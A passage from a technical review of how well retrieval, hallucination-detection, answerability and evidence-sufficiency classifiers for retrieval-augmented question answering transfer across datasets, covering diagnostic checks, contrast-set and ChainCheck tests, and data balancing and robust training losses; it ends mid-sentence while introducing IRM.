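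| Uncertainty measure | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information | −2.0% | −7.4% | −4.4% | −3.0% | −5.8% | +0.8% | −3.6% |
| Similarity of repeated answers | −2.5% | −3.8% | −3.4% | −0.9% | −2.3% | +8.0% | −0.8% |
| Average entropy | −0.5% | −1.4% | −3.9% | +0.7% | −1.8% | +7.2% | +0.1% |
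| Distance from training activations | 0.0% | −2.6% | −2.7% | +0.7% | 0.0% | +9.6% | +0.8% |

These losses are small, but the classifier also has only a small effect on the answers. On MuSiQue, the language model answered 10.6% of questions correctly without retrieval and 10.0% when it always retrieved. The 9.6% gain in the last row is relative to that 10.0%, so it amounts to about five questions out of 500.

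The retrieval decisions transferred less well than the answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how accurately the classifiers predicted whether the model could answer without retrieval. No transfer improved this accuracy, and some losses were much larger than the losses on answers. The transferred classifiers also tended to retrieve more often, which wastes computation but does little harm on datasets where retrieval usually helps.

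The comparison also includes one fine-tuned text classifier, the question-only model from Jeong and colleagues' Adaptive-RAG. It had the most stable answer accuracy on new datasets, which may be partly because it had little skill to begin with. Even in the standard tests, its AUROC for recognising questions the language model could answer alone ranged from 0.49 to 0.71.

Answer accuracy is sometimes no evidence of whether a classifier transfers to a new dataset. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small BERT variant on 500 FreshQA questions to tell single-hop from multi-hop questions. It reached an F1 of 0.82 on FreshQA test questions. They then used its output as the input to a retrieval classifier on the six question sets. On Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA, the resulting systems retrieved for essentially every question, so their answer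 accuracy was identical to that of always retrieving, regardless of how well the hop classifier worked on those sets.

### Probes for hallucination

Probes have produced both complete failures and partial successes. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors that use a language model's internal activations, including a logistic regression, a random forest and a leading published method called ReDeEP. They developed all five on RAGTruth, a dataset of language-model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations. It covers answering questions, summarising documents, and writing text from structured data.

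The detectors had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering part didn't help, even though SQuAD is also a question-answering dataset. The four detectors trained and tested this way scored 0.49 to 0.51.

The scores on RAGTruth had been misleading from the start. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that labelled only the texts from structured data as hallucinations reached an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.73 over the whole dataset, but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks. Most of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations therefore came from differences between tasks.

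Dubanowska and colleagues mostly used the layers and settings that scored best on RAGTruth as a whole. This may have made the transfer results worse, because a classifier can raise that score by recognising the task. Settings matter even for ReDeEP, which doesn't train a classifier on labelled examples. On the Dolly dataset, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

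Medical hallucination probes are less uniformly bad. Besides the BioMistral matrix shown earlier, *Readable but Not Controllable* has equivalent matrices for three more language models. Averaging their cells by how closely the training and test datasets are related gives:

| Language model | Same dataset | Related dataset | Other medical dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
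| Meditron-7B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The related pairs are again the two exams and the two versions of PubMedQA. The order is the same for every language model, but the size of the drop varies. With Llama, a probe lost only 0.06 on average when tested on a related dataset, while with PMC-LLaMA it lost 0.15 and ended up close to chance. A transfer result for one language model is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same questions.

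Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found transfer above chance in every direction they tested. They trained sparse probes, which use only a handful of a language model's neurons, to detect when Gemma 3 4B gives wrong answers. The training procedure selected between 4 and 10 of 348,160 neurons, depending on the dataset. The questions came from TriviaQA, from NQ-Open (Natural Questions without the web pages), and from BioASQ, a biomedical set. The AUROCs were:

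| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The TriviaQA probe even did slightly better on NQ-Open than the probe trained on NQ-Open. The design may have made transfer easier than in the other studies. All three datasets ask short factual questions without supplying a passage. The researchers also had the language model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. That removed the uncertain cases, which are probably the hardest to classify. This filtering would also make the scores too optimistic for a working system, which has to handle every question.

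### Finding the cause of a drop

When a classifier does badly on a new question set, a developer should first compare it with one trained on that set. If the new classifier scores much higher, there are several possible explanations:

| Possible cause | How to check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or base rate | Compare AUROC with accuracy at the old threshold, and retrain with the new dataset's base rate | AUROC is good but accuracy is poor, or retraining closes the gap |
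| A different meaning of the label | Relabel a sample of the new dataset by the training dataset's rules | The classifier agrees much better with the new labels |
| Nothing to gain | Compare the best fixed policy with a perfect choice for each question | The two give nearly the same answer accuracy |
| New topics | Hold out topics within the training dataset | The score falls by a similar amount |
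| A cue specific to the training dataset | Remove or balance the cue, then retrain | Transfer improves |

These causes can occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. The check for whether there was anything to gain applies only when measuring the whole system's performance, because a classifier can have a perfect AUROC and still not improve any answers.

#### Threshold and base rate

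Several probes ranked examples better than they classified them. In Cavus and colleagues' experiment, the NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.540, where chance is 0.5. The BioASQ probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on both other datasets, despite AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.65. A new threshold could greatly improve the NQ-Open probe's balanced accuracy on BioASQ, but the BioASQ probe would still be a weak classifier on the other two datasets.

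Kamiński and colleagues met the same problem when they used answerability probes to decide when a language model should abstain. For two of the models, they tested probes on types of question left out of the probes' training. With the threshold set on the training data, these probes flagged 94–99% of mathematics problems for abstention and no SQuAD questions. But in seven of eight cases, the probes still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones from the same dataset more often than chance.

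The base rate can also affect what a classifier learns, and adjusting the threshold won't fix that. Only 89 of Llama's 4,992 answers to artificial PubMedQA questions were hallucinations, and a probe can easily pick up accidental features from so few positives. But a difference in base rate doesn't explain every drop in the medical matrices. Llama hallucinated at similar rates on MedMCQA (22.4%) and labelled PubMedQA (20.7%), yet the MedMCQA probe scored 0.63 on labelled PubMedQA, while the probe trained on that dataset scored 0.83. The labelled PubMedQA probe scored 0.56 on MedMCQA, while MedMCQA's own probe scored 0.86.

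#### A different meaning of the label

Two datasets can use the same label for different things. Kamiński and colleagues chose six datasets, two for each of three reasons a question may be unanswerable: a mathematics problem omits a quantity, a passage omits a fact, or nobody knows the answer.

Probes transferred reliably when questions in both datasets were unanswerable for the same reason. Those trained on one mathematics set scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, and those trained on either SQuAD 2.0 or MuSiQue scored 0.77 to 0.90 on the other. MuSiQue was a demanding test because one needed paragraph in each insufficient context had been replaced with the most similar paragraph that didn't contain an answer to any step.

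When probes were tested on questions that were unanswerable for a different reason, results depended heavily on the language model and the layer. Transfer scores between mathematics and MuSiQue ranged from 0.17, a largely reversed ranking, to 0.90. Probes for questions that nobody can answer scored about 0.995 on their own dataset, SelfAware, and 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, one of the mathematics sets. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether language models represent the reasons separately. These scores suggest that they do, but controlling for vocabulary and changing the layer weakened the separation.

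Even the same reason for a question being unanswerable can mean something different in another setting. The researchers also tested the probes on conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time. The correct label changes from "underspecified" to "answerable" once the user has supplied enough detail. At the middle and late layers, where the probes work best on single questions, the probes scored 0.20 to 0.55 for three of four language models. Even at the best layer for each model, they labeled the conversation "answerable" too early in 74–98% of cases.

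Relabelling a sample can show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a change in the labelling rule. Suppose a classifier trained on MuSiQue-Full agrees with 60% of the labels in Natural Questions, which has a different rule for scattered evidence. A person then relabels 100 of these examples by MuSiQue's rule. If the classifier agrees with 85 of the new labels, most of its apparent errors came from the change of rule. If it still agrees with about 60, the drop has another cause. With 100 examples, the standard error is 4 to 5 percentage points, so only a large difference is informative.

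Training a different classifier on the same labels can also help explain a drop in accuracy. Luo and colleagues fitted a simpler classifier to the language model's activations by subtracting the average for insufficient examples from the average for sufficient ones. Trained on SQuAD 2.0 labels, it classified 90.6% of RepLiQA examples correctly, compared with 75.6% for the SQuAD adapter. The labels in the two datasets must therefore mean much the same thing, so a change of meaning is unlikely to explain most of the adapter's drop. The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely fair, because Luo and colleagues reset the simpler classifier's threshold to the median score on RepLiQA, which suits data that are exactly half positive.

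#### Nothing to gain

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Mo and colleagues' system gained almost nothing from deciding when to retrieve more passages. It answered 78.8% of questions correctly without extra retrieval, 78.7% when it always retrieved more, and 78.9% when it retrieved more only for the 54.1% of sub-questions selected by a classifier retrained on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Poor transfer can't explain this result, because the classifier had been trained on the same dataset. Mo and colleagues suggest that the first search was usually good enough because the questions are about well-known people and things.

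Equal scores for "always" and "never" don't quite prove that there was nothing to gain. Extra passages could have corrected some answers and spoiled as many others, in which case a perfect classifier would still help. The best evidence is the accuracy of a system that makes the better choice for every question. Marina and colleagues report this for the choice between answering directly and retrieving once. The table compares it with the better of the two fixed policies and with the best of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' 27 uncertainty classifiers for each dataset, chosen in hindsight:

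| Question set | Better fixed policy | Best trained classifier | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.6% | 51.2% | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 31.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 66.2% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.4% | 38.4% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 41.0% | 41.4% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.4% | 16.4% |

A perfect choice would gain 4.8 to 12.6 points over the better fixed policy, but the best trained classifiers gained at most 2.6, even on the datasets they were trained for. This small gain helps explain why answer accuracy fell so little after transfer. A classifier could still lower accuracy substantially by choosing the wrong fixed policy, since never retrieving on SQuAD loses 13.6 points. Transferred classifiers mostly avoided this because they retrieved too often rather than too rarely.

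The potential gain in this table is largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but extra retrieval did not help on that dataset in Mo and colleagues' system. Their system used a different language model and had already retrieved passages for each sub-question. Whether any gain is possible therefore depends on the system and the decision as well as the questions, so developers need to measure it for their own setup.

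#### New topics

A shared topic is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Cavus and colleagues' probe trained on general trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions. In the medical matrices, where all the datasets concern medicine, probes trained on exam questions often failed on questions about research abstracts.

A developer can estimate the effect of topic alone by grouping the training dataset's questions by subject and leaving out one subject at a time. The question style, labelling rules and method of making negatives then stay the same. If a SQuAD classifier scores 0.89 on familiar subjects, 0.87 on subjects left out of training and 0.70 on another dataset, unfamiliar subjects probably account for only a small part of the drop. The estimate will be too low if the new dataset's topics differ more from the training data than the left-out subjects differ from one another.

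#### A cue specific to the training dataset

Ruling out the other causes doesn't prove that a classifier learned dataset identity or another shortcut, because another difference between the datasets may be responsible. Dubanowska and colleagues' results fit the shortcut explanation well. A probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the language model's activations, knowing the task was enough for an AUROC of 0.71, and the detectors were close to chance on SQuAD. But SQuAD differs from RAGTruth in other ways too, so these findings don't show how much of the drop came from recognising the task.

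Removing a suspected cue is a more direct test. Kamiński and colleagues suspected that their probes for questions that nobody can answer relied on vocabulary, because word frequencies alone predicted the labels in SelfAware with an AUROC of 0.94. They fitted a model that predicts the language model's activations from word frequencies, subtracted its predictions, and trained new probes on what was left. Transfer from SelfAware to SUM improved for all six language models:

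| Language model | Original activations | Vocabulary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The labels, topics and base rates didn't change, so they can't explain the improvement. Vocabulary accounted for much of the original failure for the Gemma models and the larger Qwen model. Transfer for Granite stayed close to chance, so the likelier cause there is a difference in what the label means, or a cue that word frequencies don't capture.

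## Changing one property at a time

A classifier can score well on a new dataset without having learned the task, because a shortcut from the training dataset may work on the new one too. Suppose the developers of two datasets both create insufficient sets by deleting a needed passage. A classifier that only counts passages will do well on both datasets, and neither holding one out nor computing AUROC within each will reveal the shortcut. A more direct test is to change one property of an example at a time and record how the classifier's score changes.

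### Datasets that share a shortcut

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked how well tests on new datasets reveal shortcuts. They took ten models that find answers in a passage, all with SQuAD as their only training dataset, and ranked them in two ways. One ranking used accuracy on other question sets. The other used how much each model relied on five known shortcuts, measured on SQuAD's own validation questions. A model that uses these shortcuts prefers an answer that:

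- is close to words from the question
- is the first phrase of the right type, such as the first person's name for a "who" question
- shares rare words with the question
- shares any words with the question
- has a typical length

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Ten models form 45 pairs, and τ is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.81 means the rankings agree on about 41 pairs. A τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 25, which is little better than chance.

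They also trained a RoBERTa-Large model on each dataset and measured its average drop in accuracy where a shortcut failed. In the table, a high τ means that models that score well on the dataset tend to rely less on shortcuts.

| Dataset | As a test set: τ with low shortcut reliance | As a training set: average relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
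| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Another table in the paper gives TriviaQA's τ as 0.87. Natural Questions and SearchQA were worse guides to shortcut reliance than SQuAD itself. Averaging the five new datasets gave a τ of 0.76, so using more test sets was no better than using TriviaQA alone. Even when a dataset has a high τ, the model that ranks first on it can rely more on shortcuts than another model does. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its accuracy dropped by an average of 4.65% where a shortcut failed, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model.

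Ten models are too few to distinguish between the four highest correlations. For unrelated rankings of ten models, τ has a standard error of about 0.25, so the two lowest values are compatible with no relationship. The value for SQuAD may also be too favourable, because accuracy on SQuAD and the shortcut measurements come from the same questions.

A dataset that is good for testing models may be poor for training them. Scores on TriviaQA were the best indicator of which models avoided shortcuts, but a model trained on TriviaQA relied on shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. Scores on Natural Questions were a poor indicator, but it was about as good as SQuAD for training. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear explanation for the differences in training. They suspect that formatting makes some of the datasets worse tests, since SearchQA's contexts contain delimiters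 between sections and those of Natural Questions contain references. Scores on these datasets may mostly measure how well a model handles the format.

If datasets share shortcuts, a model can improve on a new dataset while relying more on a shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) retrained BERT with a method meant to stop it from favouring answers close to words from the question. Its F1 score on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but its measured reliance on that shortcut also rose, from 8.6 to 9.7 points.

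### Splitting a test set by whether the shortcut works

Both groups measured reliance by dividing a test set into examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails. Mikula and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Write a rule that gives each example a number, such as how many words separate the correct answer from the nearest question word.
2. Choose a threshold and split the examples into those above it and those below it.
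3. Draw 100 random samples of 800 examples from each part and compute the model's accuracy on each sample.
4. Take the 95% range of accuracies for each part, then subtract the top of the worse part's range from the bottom of the better part's. If the ranges overlap, record zero.

The result is a cautious estimate of the gap, but the gap may not come from a shortcut. Questions with long answers, for example, could be harder for everyone. SQuAD's validation set has answers from several annotators, so Mikula and colleagues could measure the same gaps for people. For answer length, the gap was 12.5 points for BERT and 13.6 for people, which gives no reason to suspect a shortcut. For the distance to question words, the gap was 8.6 points for BERT and 0.3 for people.

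Mikula and colleagues recommend searching for the threshold that gives the largest gap. A developer who does this should choose the threshold on one set of examples and measure the gap on another, because the largest of many noisy gaps tends to be larger than the true gap.

A sufficiency classifier needs a slightly different split. To test for word overlap, one part would contain the sufficient sets with high overlap and the insufficient sets with low overlap, and the other would contain the exceptions. A classifier that relies on overlap will do much worse on the exceptions. But a careful reader might too, because the two parts contain different questions.

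### Contrast sets and paired evidence

Comparing versions of the same example largely avoids this problem. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the makers of a dataset edit some of its test examples by hand, making small changes that usually change the correct label. An example's edited versions are its contrast set. Linguists have long made similar comparisons between words that differ in a single sound.

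The strictest score is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. On BoolQ, RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.1% on the original questions and 71.1% on the edited ones, and it got every version right in 59.0% of sets. Across the ten datasets, models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. The edits made the examples only slightly harder for people. Gardner and colleagues answered the examples from four of the datasets themselves, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

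Most of the edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could make them, since changing the label usually requires being able to do the task. Evidence sufficiency is partly an exception. If annotators have marked the passages a question needs, a program can remove one and change the label to "insufficient", as long as the remaining passages aren't enough to answer the question.

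Chen and colleagues describe three ways to make such pairs: delete a needed passage, replace it with another, or swap the question. The table shows each applied to the running example, whose three passages lead from Billy Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling.

| Version | Question | Passages | Sufficient? | What else has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | All three | Yes | Nothing |
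| Deletion | The same | The two about Belfast and Northern Ireland | No | There is one passage fewer |
| Substitution | The same | Those two, plus one about Giles's early life | No | The new passage may stand out |
| Question swap | What is the population of the city where Billy Giles died? | All three | No | The question has different wording |

The last column lists what a classifier could use instead of judging sufficiency. For deletion, the simplest repair is to shorten the sufficient version too. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) turned each HotpotQA question into three versions with nine paragraphs each. Two of them lack one of the needed paragraphs and the third lacks a distractor, so a classifier can't identify the sufficient version by counting paragraphs. For the other two methods, the cue audit suggests substituting a passage that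 is on topic and swapping in a question that somebody wrote about the same passages.

Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the sufficient version scores higher than the insufficient one, with ties counting half. For n pairs with scores s⁺ and s⁻,

$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_i^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_i^-]\Bigr)$$

where 𝟏[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Chance is 0.5, which is also what a classifier gets on deletion and substitution pairs if it recognises only the dataset or the question.

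A stricter score uses labels instead of rankings. For MuSiQue-Full, Trivedi and colleagues give a model credit for a pair only if it labels both versions correctly. If the sufficient version scores 0.9 and the insufficient one 0.7, the ranking is right, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model labels both sufficient and gets no credit. Always giving the same label scores zero, and random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. The strict score suits a system that has to decide whether to abstain, while the ranking shows whether the classifier detects the difference between the versions.

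Ties can make a model look worse in the ranking than it is. When Chen and colleagues asked a frontier model whether the passages were sufficient, it gave the same yes-or-no answer for both versions in 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Its average paired accuracy was 0.784. The model might have ranked some of the tied pairs correctly if it had given a score with more than two possible values.

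### When the edit becomes the shortcut

In the paired tests in *SURE-RAG* (2026), a classifier always rated full evidence as more likely to support the answer than incomplete or irrelevant evidence, and it ranked full evidence above evidence that refuted the answer 96.8% of the time. The classifier may have responded to the missing support or to signs that somebody had altered the evidence. Telling which requires testing it on evidence that has been altered but is still sufficient.

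Han and colleagues built their test, ChainCheck, around such a version. They start with two passages joined by a name, which they call the bridge. In the running example, Belfast links the passage about Giles's death to the one about Northern Ireland. ChainCheck replaces the bridge in one or both passages:

| Version | First passage | Second passage | Chain | Edited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
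| A | Giles died in Belfast | Belfast is in Northern Ireland | Intact | 0 |
| B | Giles died in Lisbon | Lisbon is in Northern Ireland | Intact | 2 |
| D | Giles died in Belfast | Lisbon is in Northern Ireland | Broken | 1 |

Version B is false, but it still answers the question, because a reader who accepts the passages can follow the chain from Giles to the pound sterling. Han and colleagues could not construct Version C, which would have a broken chain and no edit, because breaking the chain requires an edit.

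Let AUC(X > Y) be the paired accuracy of version X against version Y. The ordinary test result is AUC(A > D), and ChainCheck adds three numbers:

$$\text{chain effect} = \text{AUC}(B > D) - 0.5$$

$$\text{edit effect} = \text{AUC}(A > B) - 0.5$$

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{chain effect} - |\text{edit effect}|$$

An ideal classifier scores A and B equally and D lower, so its chain effect is 0.5, its edit effect 0 and its selectivity 0.5. A classifier that only counts edits ranks A first, D second and B last. It gets a perfect 1.0 on the ordinary test, but its chain effect is −0.5, its edit effect 0.5 and its selectivity −1. Han and colleagues call a system chain-selective if the 95% interval for its selectivity is entirely above zero.

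Han and colleagues replaced names because deletion is easy to detect. Their surface-feature classifier scored 0.959 on MuSiQue when they removed all the supporting passages and 0.922 when they removed one, compared with 0.568 when they replaced the bridge. A program checked every set of versions, for example that the untouched passages were identical and that each edited passage still shared the same words with the question. The shared-word check rejected 125 of 463 test pairs. They also dropped questions that the language model could answer without any passages.

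#### Results on MuSiQue

The eight main systems all use the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Five are small classifiers trained on its activations, and two are adapters. Han and colleagues trained these seven to tell A from D on MuSiQue and never showed them B. The eighth, the judge, is the model with no extra training, prompted to say whether the evidence is sufficient. Its score is the probability of "yes". None of the eight is a BERT-sized cross-encoder, but all of them process the question and passages in one prompt.

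On the ordinary test with 447 pairs, a probe on one layer scored 0.970, both adapters scored 0.996 and the judge scored 0.893. The table shows five of the systems on the 324 pairs that also had a valid version B:

| System | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 36 | 0.968 | −0.025 | 0.438 | −0.463 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.912 | 0.120 | 0.265 | −0.145 |
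| Classifier with attention over passages | 0.992 | 0.228 | 0.420 | −0.191 |
| Adapter that answers yes or no | 0.994 | 0.395 | 0.438 | −0.043 |
| Judge | 0.889 | 0.312 | 0.102 | 0.210 |

All seven trained systems reacted more to the edit than to the broken chain, although for the yes-or-no adapter the difference was within the margin of error. The layer-36 probe scored 0.968 on the ordinary test but was no better than chance at ranking B above D. It had apparently learned to recognise edited text. The judge was the only one of the eight systems that was chain-selective, yet it had the lowest score on the ordinary test.

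The judge's remaining edit effect may come from its world knowledge, which contradicts the claim that Lisbon is in Northern Ireland. When Han and colleagues replaced real names with invented ones, the judge's edit effect fell from 0.102 to 0.000, but the edit still affected the trained systems. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets of names cover somewhat different questions.

Han and colleagues defined selectivity only after seeing these results, so they fixed their hypotheses and tested them on another 122 pairs. The judge was again the only one of the eight with an interval above zero (0.139, from 0.025 to 0.262), but it no longer had the lowest ordinary score. Being untrained was not enough to make a system chain-selective. Of four untrained judges built on other language models, only one was chain-selective on these pairs, and another, phi-4, reacted more to the edit. The new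 pairs share documents with the training data, so they only weakly confirm the results for the trained systems.

Part of the trained systems' poor selectivity came from ChainCheck's design. Version B has two edited passages and D has only one, so a system that penalises edits is biased towards ranking B below D. Han and colleagues therefore made a version D′ with two edits in which, for example, Giles dies in Oslo and Lisbon is in Northern Ireland. Replacing D with D′ changed the layer-36 probe's chain effect on the 122 pairs from −0.205 to 0.180. The edit still affected the probe more than the chain did, but by less than the original figures suggested.

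#### Other question sets

The pattern did not hold up well on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The systems trained on MuSiQue still reacted strongly to edits there, but they also reacted to broken chains, and most had positive selectivity. The judge's selectivity was 0.163 and the last-layer probe's was 0.159. Han and colleagues don't know why the results differ. Hiding the passage titles, which might have revealed the substitution, changed the chain effects by at most a few hundredths.

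HotpotQA provided the strongest test, with 2,276 pairs that share no documents with one another. Neither pattern replicated by the criteria that Han and colleagues had fixed on MuSiQue. One of the six trained systems in the hypothesis did not react clearly more to the edit than to the chain. The judge's selectivity was 0.018 (interval −0.007 to 0.042), so it was not chain-selective, although three of the four other judges were.

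The unequal number of edits affected these results too. With D′ in place of D, the judge's selectivity on HotpotQA rose to 0.171, and those of the six trained systems ranged from −0.019 to 0.125. The judge still scored higher than all six, but most of their apparent tendency to detect edits had disappeared. These results show that training on edited negatives can produce an edit detector without the ordinary score revealing it, but they don't support a general rule that it does.

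#### Cancelling the effect of each passage

Han and colleagues then compared only edited passages with one another. With Lisbon and Oslo as replacement names, write LO for a set whose first passage names Lisbon and whose second names Oslo. The chain is intact in LL and OO and broken in LO and OL. Their statistic averages four comparisons:

$$\text{CS4} = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl[W(LL > OL) + W(LL > LO) + W(OO > OL) + W(OO > LO)\bigr] - 0.5$$

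where W is again paired accuracy. LL and OL differ only in whether the first passage names Lisbon or Oslo. OO and LO differ in the same way, but with the names reversed. A scorer that rates each passage separately and adds the ratings must therefore win one of these comparisons and lose the other, or tie both. The same is true of the other two comparisons, so its CS4 is exactly zero. The highest possible value is 0.5.

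On 2,214 HotpotQA pairs, all 11 systems tested had a CS4 between 0.308 and 0.484, so none was only rating passages one by one. But every system also scored a broken set lower when Han and colleagues edited a second passage in it, so the scores depended on the edits as well as on the link between passages.

Two simple baselines scored highly on these tests. One used a language model to compute the probability of each passage, without connecting one passage to another. It scored 0.997 on the ordinary comparison of A with D, because an edited passage is usually less probable than the original. Surface features such as word overlap had not captured this cue. The other baseline only checked whether the name in the first passage matched the title of the second, and it reached the maximum CS4 of 0.5.

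### What a paired test can establish

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets are better at revealing failures than at proving skill. If a classifier can't rank the original passages above a set with a needed fact missing, it hasn't learned to judge sufficiency on those examples. A classifier that ranks them correctly may have relied on something else, because the two sets also differ in ways other than sufficiency.

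Han and colleagues draw a similarly narrow conclusion from ChainCheck, that the systems respond to edits and to whether the two passages contain the same name. They do not claim to have shown that any system reasons over several steps, because a system can get a perfect CS4 just by matching names.

The missing version C further limits the conclusions, because ChainCheck measures the response to a broken chain only in edited text. A system might respond differently to unedited passages that lack a link. No person checked whether the edited passages read naturally, and three language models rated them much less natural than the originals.

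Outside researchers can repeat only some of the work. The MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA records are public, along with a program that computes the contrasts. The HotpotQA records, the trained systems and the code for building the versions are private, so they can't yet check the failed replication or the CS4 results.

A developer who builds an edited test can still apply the main idea with little extra work by including a version with a harmless edit and editing the same number of passages in the versions being compared. Han and colleagues also advise keeping the batches the same when a model scores the versions in separate runs. In their experiments, grouping the inputs into different batches changed one judge's ranking in 17 of 2,214 pairs and moved a single score by 0.992, for reasons they could not explain.

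Another option is to find pairs that contain no edited or artificial text. Chen and colleagues ran a keyword search and an embedding search on each question and kept the 3,149 cases where only one method's top five passages included everything needed to answer it. Their scorer, RINSE, ranked the sufficient set higher 81.3% of the time on average across five datasets. However, the two sets can differ in several passages at once, and a scorer might do well by recognizing which search method produced each set. On HotpotQA, always choosing the embedding-based set would have been right 79.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% for RINSE.

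## Training classifiers that transfer

A developer whose classifier fails these tests can change its training data, loss or input. They can also prompt a language model instead of training a classifier. The data come first because several of the other fixes depend on them.

### Balancing the data

Training on several sources usually helps, as it did in Lee and Kang's image experiments. But unless every source contains both labels at similar rates, the classifier can use the dataset an example came from to help predict its label.

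One way to equalise the rates is to weight each example by 1/n, where n is the number of examples with the same dataset and label. In a dataset with 800 positives and 200 negatives, each positive gets a weight of 1/800 and each negative 1/200, so the two labels count equally. The other way is to discard 600 of the positives, leaving 200 examples of each label. Weighting wastes less data. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted ones, compared with the 400 left after discarding.

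Weighting can lose its effect during long training, though. On separable data, linear classifiers approach the max-margin solution, which depends on the examples but not on their weights. Discarding examples can change that solution. A fine-tuned cross-encoder may behave similarly, since it can also fit nearly all of its training data. If so, discarding examples or stopping early would be safer.

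Most of the evidence that balancing helps comes from outside question answering, such as Tsue and colleagues' study of mammograms and Polak and colleagues' study of speech recordings. A smaller gap between pooled and left-out scores isn't enough to show that balancing helped, because the gap can also shrink when the pooled score falls.

Weighting can't supply a label that a source lacks. HotpotQA has no insufficient sets, so a developer has to make them and match them to the sufficient ones. To train one part of their RINSE scorer, Chen and colleagues replaced the answer sentences in Natural Questions passages with other text of the same length on the same topic. This controls for both length and topic and needs no new annotation.

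ChainCheck's results suggest that even well-matched negatives can show signs of editing. An obvious precaution is to make harmless edits to the positives too. Han and colleagues never trained their systems on such positives, so how much this would help is still unknown.

### Four alternatives to the ordinary loss

Write R_d(f) for the average cross-entropy of a classifier f on dataset d. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average over all n examples, so a dataset with n_d examples has a weight of n_d/n. The simplest change is to choose other weights:

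$$\sum_d w_d\,R_d(f)$$

Weighting whole datasets takes almost no effort and stops the largest one from dominating training, but it doesn't change the base rate within any of them.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\max_g R_g(f)$$

The choice of groups determines which errors training concentrates on. In the earlier pool with base rates of 80% and 20%, the rule that labels each example by its source is wrong 20% of the time in both datasets. If each dataset is a group, neither group has a higher error rate for training to focus on. If each combination of dataset and label is a group, the rule is wrong on every example in two of the four groups, and training will concentrate on those. Group DRO can also keep concentrating on a group whose loss is high only because its labels are noisy. A variant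 in *RobustDebias* (2026) uses only the k largest losses in each group to find the worst group, which could make it even more sensitive to wrong labels.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every dataset. The usual practical version adds a penalty:

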